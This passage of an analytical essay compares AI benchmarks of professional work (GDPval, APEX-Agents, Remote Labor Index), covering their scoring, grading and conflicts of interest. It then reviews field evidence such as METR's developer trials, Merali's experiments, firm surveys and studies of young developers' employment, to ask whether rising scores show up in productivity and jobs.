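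Each agent tried every task eight times. GPT-5.2 passed on 23.0% of its attempts. It passed 40% of the tasks at least once and 11% every time. If it had the same 23% chance on every task, it would have passed about 88% of them at least once. Its success therefore depends heavily on the task, much as METR found with GPT-5.

The task writers could test drafts on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, then revise them to make the tasks harder. Those three models later scored 18.3%, 18.4% and 18.4%. The writers did not use Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2, which led the ranking, for this testing, so part of those two models' lead may come from how the tasks were made.

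### Why one model gets three such different scores

| Model | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% | 18.3% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 71% | 23.0% | 2.5% |

GPT-5.2 scored 32 points higher than GPT-5 on GDPval but succeeded on only two more RLI projects. One reason is that GDPval tasks mostly involve research and writing, while RLI projects require 3D models, animation or music, which current models handle less well. The amount of work doesn't explain the difference, since APEX-Agents tasks take people the least time and GPT-5.2 did far worse on them than on GDPval.

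The scoring rules also differ. A report with one wrong figure can still beat a professional's report on GDPval, but it fails on APEX-Agents if the figure is on the checklist. On APEX-Agents, GPT-5.2 met 38.7% of the requirements on average and completed 23.0% of the tasks. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), a report on a newer model, similarly describes GDPval as emphasising the quality of a finished product and APEX-Agents as emphasising sustained work under strict criteria.

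Differences in test conditions add to the gap. GPT-5.2 ran at extra-high reasoning effort on GDPval, high on APEX-Agents and medium on the RLI. The harness can matter as much as reasoning effort. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), a study of agents' tools, ran APEX-Agents with its own harness and default reasoning settings, and warns that its scores are not comparable with those on the public leaderboard.

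The RLI results also contradict an assumption behind METR's time horizons, that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. Models did best on GDPval tasks under two hours and worse on longer ones, but their success rate on the RLI stayed flat or rose slightly with the freelancer's hours. Models still fail at transcribing music, which is quick for a skilled person, yet they finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours.

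### Looks, correctness and the graders

Claude Opus 4.1 came first on GDPval mainly because of its layout and slide design, whereas GPT-5 was more accurate. GPT-5's win rate rose by about five points after OpenAI told it to check the appearance of its files, let it download material from the web and had it pick the best of four attempts. Graders may have recognised models by their style, and Grok sometimes named itself in its answers.

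OpenAI's defence is that style and format are part of professional work, and that experts rejected models' answers most often because the models had not followed the instructions. This defence is reasonable for a slide deck. But in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) note that little is known about whether graders judged as a paying customer would or relied on surface features.

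GDPval's experts agreed with one another in 71% of cases. Each model gets nine comparisons per task, which largely averages out random disagreements but not a shared preference for attractive files.

The RLI's judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but random judging could produce nearly the same agreement because they rejected almost everything at launch. Two judges who each accepted 3% of the projects at random would agree in 0.97² + 0.03², or 94.2%, of cases. Judges spent an average of 11.4 minutes on projects that had taken a person 29 hours. Mazeika and colleagues reduced the risk of false successes by rechecking every accepted deliverable. They expect agreement to fall as AI work becomes more complex, and suggest using more experienced judges and giving them more time.

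Some faults are easy to miss in that time. For an architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice. The Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge and adjusted its strictness until it matched people's verdicts on four earlier models. The AI judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25% for human judges, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%. It ranked the models well but greatly overstated their success, so the center still uses people for the official score.

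An AI judge is better suited to APEX-Agents, where most requirements are facts such as a number or a legal conclusion. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with experts on 98.5% of 747 verdicts, but it also ranked first on the benchmark it was grading. Mercor replies that the judge doesn't see how an agent worked, and that it wrongly accepted only one of the 84 requirements it checked in its own model's work. With only 84 checks, the true error rate could be as high as about 6%, so a moderate bias is still possible.

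### Who makes the tests and who benefits

All three benchmarks come from organisations with an interest in AI. OpenAI tests its own products on GDPval, and Mercor and Scale AI work with AI developers. Jones (2025) reported in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, was also an adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI. xAI's Grok 4 was among the first models tested on the RLI.

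The launch results don't look like favouritism, because a competitor's model beat OpenAI's on GDPval and every model failed nearly all of the RLI's projects. Outsiders can also check some of the work, since Mercor published all 480 APEX-Agents tasks with their answers and its testing software, and OpenAI published 220 GDPval tasks. Publishing tasks makes contamination more likely, so the RLI keeps 230 of its projects secret. The official ranking, Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, states that only those 230 count. But its percentages match whole numbers of projects out of 240, so the ten public ones seem to count as well. They could change a score by at most about four points.

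OpenAI has since moved to a test that is harder for outsiders to check. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes GDPval v2 as an internal benchmark of longer projects in consulting, finance and design. It gives GPT-6.2 Astra's result as a gain of 6.2 points over the previous model, so readers can't tell how often the model matches a professional.

The choice of occupations is also in dispute. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, argue that choosing fields by their share of the economy is a mistake because AI's effects are concentrated in a few areas. Their benchmark covers fields such as chip design and quantitative trading and leaves out government and real estate. They are promoting a rival product, but a test of where the best models earn the most money does need different tasks from a test of how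 much ordinary office work AI can do. Patwardhan and colleagues wanted a broad range of occupations, partly to include those where people have only begun to use AI.

### Epoch AI's reviews: useful assistants, incomplete employees

Brand and Burnham expect scores on all three benchmarks to rise along with AI's real usefulness, because the tasks cover a wide range of expert work that takes people hours or days. They compare the benchmarks to SWE-bench Verified, which covers only a small part of programming. High scores on such benchmarks would mean that people delegate more tasks to AI and spend more time planning and checking, as programmers already do.

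According to the three papers, high scores would not show that AI can take over whole jobs. In all three tests, the model gets one fixed request and delivers one result. It can't ask the client what the request means or revise the work after feedback. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index supply the relevant files, while in APEX-Agents the agent must find them among irrelevant ones. None of the tasks requires knowledge of a company's wider plans and policies.

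OpenAI tested the effect of missing context by cutting its instructions to 42% of their original length, removing details such as where to find certain data. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out what was needed. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes a harder test of the same problem, AA-Briefcase, in which a model has to piece together multi-week projects from thousands of messages, transcripts and data files. Claude Fable 5 led but met every requirement on only 3% of the tasks. The stronger models tended to miss details that appear only when several sources are combined.

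The scores may also be too low for some uses. Brand and Burnham suspected that the harnesses for the RLI and APEX-Agents limited models' performance. APEX-Agents gave models 79 special tools, many of which only wrapped ordinary programming tools that the models could probably have used better directly. The Center for AI Safety has since switched to developers' everyday coding programs.

Epoch AI then built a test from its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded models by the standards they apply to colleagues. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best in October 2026, averaging 65% of the points. In an earlier trial, the researcher Anson Ho had tried to hand parts of one job to models, which failed every task.

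In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two that lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, and none met the standard for an employee. The index is a good guide to which model is stronger, but leading it evidently doesn't mean a model can do a colleague's work. The tasks come from a single small research organisation, though, so another employer might find the models more or less useful. Hong's result fits Epoch AI's polling, which found that people who use AI at work still mostly use it for only part of a task.

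### What a perfect score would mean

A model that scored 100% on GDPval would never lose a comparison with the professional, a result no human expert could expect against an equal. The score would show that AI can produce excellent documents from complete instructions in 44 occupations, but not that the model can find out what a client wants or that every file is free of hidden errors.

A score of 100% on the RLI would mean that AI can replace freelancers on a large variety of finished projects, including the visual work where models are weakest. Mazeika and colleagues argue that such a system would probably also be general enough to learn new jobs, provided that its developers had not trained it for the test. But the RLI covers only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. It excludes tutoring, team projects and other work that requires contact with the client, and Mazeika and colleagues say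 that a model scoring 100% could still do worse than people on such work.

A perfect score on APEX-Agents would show that an agent can reliably handle well-defined tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law. In Mercor's survey, 227 professionals in these fields spent 47% of their time on such core work and most of the rest on meetings, messages, administration and learning.

Checking would also limit the gain. In OpenAI's formula, even with a 100% win rate, the model would take 4.5 minutes and the expert would spend 109 minutes on review, which together make up 28% of the original time. If professionals saved the other 72% on the 47% of their week that goes to core work, they would free about a third of their working time. They could save more by checking less, but they would risk missing catastrophic answers.

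## Field studies: whether higher scores show up in productivity, firms and jobs

The estimates of time saved for GDPval and APEX-Agents are calculated from how professionals might use a model. Other researchers have used randomised trials, payroll records and company surveys to measure what happens when people actually work with one. Most of these studies can show whether AI helps, but very few can show whether a model with a higher benchmark score helps more.

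### What would count as evidence

Researchers can directly test how well a benchmark score predicts results at work by randomly assigning models of different strength to comparable workers and measuring the same outcome for each worker. They can also repeat the same trial as models' scores rise.

Both designs are rare. Most trials compare workers who have one AI tool with workers who have none. If support staff resolve 14% more issues per hour with an assistant, an employer learns that this assistant was useful, but not how much more a model scoring ten points higher on a benchmark would help. The model is often out of date by the time the results appear, and researchers rarely repeat the trial with its successor. The main exceptions are two experiments by Ali Merali, an economist at Yale University, and a trial that METR ran twice with some of the same people.

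### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's first trial. The 16 participants contributed regularly to large open-source projects, which averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and had worked on them for an average of five years. They listed 246 real bug fixes and new features they wanted to work on, each about two hours long, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. For nearly every task, a simulated coin toss then decided whether AI was allowed. When it was, most participants used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid participants $150 an hour.

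Earlier studies had counted lines of code or pull requests. Such counts can rise without any gain, for instance when a developer splits one change into several. METR's participants defined their tasks before the coin toss, so the trial could compare times:

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

An S of −0.50 would mean that AI halves the time. The table sets the result beside what people expected.

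| Estimate | Change in time per task with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' belief after the trial | −20% |
| Measured | +19% (95% interval +2% to +39%) |

The AI tasks took 34% longer on average before adjustment. The developers had forecast that these tasks would be slightly harder, and a regression that corrects for this lowers the figure to 19%. The confidence interval is wide but excludes a speed-up.

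Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found support for five, including the developers' overconfidence in AI and the size of the projects. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. They slowed down more on the tasks they knew best. The subgroups are too small for firm conclusions, and the researchers warn against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code.

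Claude 3.7 Sonnet had solved more than 60% of SWE-bench Verified's tasks, which is consistent with the slowdown. The developer still has to find out which of the model's attempts are wrong and bring the others up to the project's standards. Someone who already knows where the fault is can save little time by using the model.

### A second trial that developers avoided

METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex had become more widely used since the first experiment. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones, but the intervals for the change in time both include zero (−38% to +9% and −15% to +9%).

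METR calls the data an unreliable signal, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. Developers who ran several agents at once could not say how long each task had taken.

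One developer described holding back tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. For example, if AI saves 4% on ten two-hour tasks, they take 19.2 hours instead of 20. With one held-back task added, the total is 21.2 hours instead of 40, a saving of 47%. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* puts the overall speed-up in METR's data at 6%, with values from 5% to 25% for different tasks and developers.

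The first trial may have had the same problem to a lesser degree. A participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that they did not submit tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

If the two trials were comparable, the time developers took with AI would have fallen from 119% to 82% of the time they took without it, a drop of 31%. METR's time horizon for the best model more than doubled between April and November 2025, so score and outcome moved in the same direction. But the first figure covers all 16 developers and the second only the ten who returned, and the intervals overlap. This is weak evidence that higher scores bring larger time savings, and METR says only that developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year earlier.

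METR plans shorter, more intensive experiments and trials with fixed tasks. It has also surveyed 349 technical workers (METR, 2026). The median respondent believed AI had made their work three times as fast and 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the value question was worded. METR expected the speed figure to be higher than the value figure, because people also use AI for quick jobs they would otherwise have skipped.

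METR gives reasons to discount these answers. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded. Its own staff, who know the 2025 result, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two questions. It could see the public work of two of them and judged that both had overstated the gain.

### Workers with weaker and stronger models

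In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024), 300 professional translators worked on short texts with one of 13 language models or with none. A sequel with the same main title (Merali, 2025) used the same design for consultants, data analysts and managers. Their tasks included revising a report, testing statistical data and reviewing a supplier's contract. Experienced professionals graded the results out of seven, and good grades earned a bonus.

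| | Translators | Consultants, analysts and managers |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 300 | Over 500 |
| Average time per task | 10 minutes without AI | 26 minutes |
| Effect of ten times more training compute on time | −12.3% | About −6%, not significant |
| Effect of ten times more training compute on the grade | +0.25 points | None |

Both experiments measure model progress by training compute instead of benchmark scores, and the second also uses release date. In the second experiment, each year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8%. METR's time horizon has doubled about 2.8 times a year since 2023, so each doubling corresponded to about 3% less working time on Merali's tasks. The effect is in the direction one would expect from the trackers, but it is small compared with the rise in scores.

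Merali attributes 56% of the yearly gain to compute and the rest to better methods, but this split is much less certain than it looks. The compute effect has a p-value of about 0.31, so chance alone would produce an effect at least this large about three times in ten. I estimate from that value that tenfold compute could mean anything from 16% less time on a task to 6% more.

The most important result is that, on the analytical tasks, people with AI averaged a quality grade of about 4.35 whichever model they had, compared with 3.52 for people without AI. When Merali had the models do these tasks alone, their grades rose by about half a point for every tenfold increase in compute, and the best models scored above 6. People improved the weak models' drafts and made the strong models' answers worse. A bonus required a grade of 5, so participants with the best models could have earned more by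 submitting the model's answer unchanged. They apparently couldn't tell that it was better than their own version. On these tasks, a benchmark of the models alone would have wrongly predicted a large rise in the quality of people's work.

The translators' grades did improve with stronger models, perhaps because a professional can judge a translation more easily than a business analysis. A tenfold increase in compute saved more time for translators who had been slow on a first task without AI (21.1%) than for those who had been fast (4.9%).

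Participants in the second experiment had only a chat window. The yearly time saving was 10.7% on analytical tasks, but only 4.8%, and not statistically significant, on tasks that required tools, such as making slides or charts. Agents that can use those tools might have done better. The tasks were also short, and workers recruited online may take less care than employees with a reputation to protect.

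Merali extrapolates the results to a 20% rise in American productivity over ten years. The formula multiplies the share of tasks exposed to AI (19.9%), labour's share of costs (57%) and the share of labour costs saved. Merali enters a productivity gain of 175% for the last of these, but savings can't exceed 100%. A worker who is 175% more productive needs 36% of the original time, a saving of 64%, and with that figure the formula gives about 7%.

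### Support, software and accounting

Stanford HAI collected field experiments in its 2026 report, most of them with positive results.

| Workers | AI tool | Outcome | Change | Who gained most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support agents | Conversational assistant | Issues resolved per hour | +14% to 15% | Less experienced agents (30% to 35%) |
| Software developers | GitHub Copilot | Pull requests completed | +26% | Junior developers |
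| Accountants | AI-based accounting | Weekly client support | +55% | Experienced accountants |

Stanford HAI concludes that gains are largest where work consists of well-defined, repeatable tasks with clear checks on quality. The percentages are not comparable, because some count resolved issues, which are close to what the employer wants, and others count pull requests, which are a step towards it that developers can make smaller or larger. The report also lists METR's first trial as a 19% loss of speed, although taking 19% longer means working 16% more slowly.

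Stronger models haven't always produced larger gains either. According to Merali, the support assistant used a GPT-based model from 2020 or 2021, far weaker than the Claude models that slowed METR's developers four years later. Becker and colleagues cite an early trial of Copilot in which developers wrote a basic web server 56% faster, but the task was simple and resembled much of the model's training data. Differences between jobs and workers can evidently outweigh several years of progress in models, so a score alone is a poor guide to the gain in a particular workplace.

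### From faster coding to company profits

Individual gains can also shrink before they reach the company's results. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used records of 300 million work events to follow 718 firms that adopted coding assistants and agents at different times. They compared firms that had just adopted a tool with firms that had not yet adopted one. Both kinds of tool raised coding productivity, but software output and employment changed by less than the coding gains would imply. With agents, the bottleneck was code review, which took longer and involved more comments, and more changes needed revision.

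A panel of 22,000 developers run by the analytics company Faros AI shows a similar pattern. *Vibe Coding* reports that individual gains persisted up to May 2026, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request grew several times faster. This is consistent with METR's finding that maintainers would reject many fixes that pass SWE-bench's tests.

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. AI was in use at 69% of firms, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over three years. The average productivity gain was about 0.29%, according to Business Standard's *AI's productivity promise remains elusive for 90% executives, study finds*. If all of it came from the 11% of firms that reported an effect, those firms gained about 2.6% on average.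 The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, or 4% of a 40-hour week, so even if AI doubled what they got done in that time, their total output would rise by only 4%.

McKinsey's survey shows a similar gap between individual and company gains. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 80% of 1,719 participants surveyed in May and June 2026 said AI had improved their own productivity. Only 37% said it had contributed anything to their company's operating profit, about the same share as in 2025. Over roughly the same period, the share whose companies were scaling up AI rose from 38% to 44%, and the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from about 147 to 162.

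The flat 37% is weaker evidence than it seems because it covers any reported effect on profit, so it would stay the same if companies with small gains began to see large ones. However, the share of respondents reporting a significant effect worth at least 5% of profit was also flat, at about 6%. Each response is one person's impression of a whole company, and McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI.

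Companies have also overestimated job losses from AI. In 2025, 32% of McKinsey's survey respondents expected AI to reduce their workforce within a year, but a year later 14% reported a reduction, according to McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*.

### Young software developers

Stanford HAI reports that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen nearly 20%, while employment of older developers has grown. Its list of main findings dates the fall from 2024, but the underlying chapter measures it from a peak in 2022 to September 2025.

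In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) introduce their study with the rise in SWE-bench scores from 4.4% to 71.7%. Using data from ADP, the largest American payroll software provider, they group occupations by exposure to AI and compare workers within the same firm, so that a firm's general troubles don't distort the result. By September 2025, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen 16% relative to the least exposed, while employment of experienced workers was stable. The August 2026 revision extends the data to June and puts the gap for young workers at 19%, but finds no widespread job losses across the economy.

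Other economists doubt that AI caused the fall in entry-level hiring. In Hawaii Public Radio's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), David Deming of Harvard says junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release, and suspects remote work, which makes it harder to train beginners. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) raises the same objection about timing. According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), Lambert and Schindler found that remote work explains the fall better than AI does in four countries. But jobs that can be done remotely are often jobs that AI can do, and the correlation of 0.7 between the two makes their effects hard to separate. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that their result holds when they exclude remote occupations or technology firms.

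Anders Humlum of the University of Chicago looks at firms that pay for AI. In a study of more than 21,000 American firms by the companies Ramp and Revelio Labs, entry-level employment at the firms that spent the most on AI grew by 12% in the two years after adoption. This growth is hard to reconcile with AI simply replacing workers, but it doesn't disprove it, because a growing company may buy more AI and hire more people for the same reason.

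Other data on how AI affects jobs are inconclusive. Entry-level job advertisements in the United States fell by 7.5% in the year to May 2026 while senior ones rose by 14.7%, according to *The Capability Transfer* (2026), but either AI or remote work could explain the gap, since both would favour experienced staff. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) lists American and Swedish studies that found declines for young workers in jobs exposed to AI, and others that found no distinct change after language models appeared. National studies of Denmark and the United States in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no clear link between AI and total employment.

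Benchmark scores give limited evidence about when AI could have begun to affect jobs. Young developers' employment peaked in 2022, and a year later Claude 2 still solved only 2% of SWE-bench's tasks, so AI that could repair real software did not start the decline. The gap between exposed and less exposed occupations began to widen in mid-2024, when models could solve about a third of SWE-bench Verified, and it grew as scores rose. AI may well account for part of the later gap, but many other things changed during those two years. A stronger test would check whether jobs fell most in the occupations where scores had risen most.

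### Three explanations of the gap

Scores have risen much faster than any of these measures of productivity or profit. The three usual explanations make different predictions.

| Explanation | Prediction for trials | Prediction for firms and the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Scores overstate capability | Small gains even for willing users, with little improvement from better models | Small effects that stay small |
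| Adoption lags capability | Clear gains for individuals, larger with better models | Gains that shrink on the way to output and profit, then grow as firms reorganise |
| Statistics are slow and blunt | Clear gains for individuals | Effects visible in detailed records before they appear in averages |

METR's first trial supports the view that scores overstate capability, and so do the fixes that pass tests but would be rejected by maintainers. Merali's quality results count against that view, because the strongest models did excellent work alone and people failed to use it. METR's second trial also counts against it, because it suggests, despite its flaws, that the slowdown of early 2025 did not last.

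Economy-wide statistics are a blunt measure of AI's effects. American productivity grew by 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the previous decade. Erik Brynjolfsson interprets this as the upward part of a "J-curve", in which companies first spend money reorganising around a technology and only later see the gains. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* notes that spending on AI infrastructure may have driven the growth instead, and that Brynjolfsson co-founded a company that helps businesses adopt AI. Executives report a gain of 0.29% over three years, or about 0.1 points a year. Productivity growth rose by 1.3 points, so the gain they report would account for less than a tenth of the increase.

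Blunt measures can't be the whole explanation, though, because Chen and Stratton had detailed records of daily work and still found that coding gains did not fully reach output. Their result fits slow adoption best, provided that adoption means changing how work is reviewed and organised, not just buying the tools. A European study in Stanford HAI's collection, covering 12,000 firms, is consistent with this. AI raised labour productivity by 4%, and firms that spent more on training gained more.

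The evidence therefore suggests that lagging adoption is the main cause and that overstated scores are a smaller one in demanding work. The main difficulty for this view is that McKinsey's figure stayed flat at 37% while more companies were scaling up AI and should have begun to see a profit. The executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, nearly five times what they reported for the last three. Repeating the survey in 2029 would show whether they were right.
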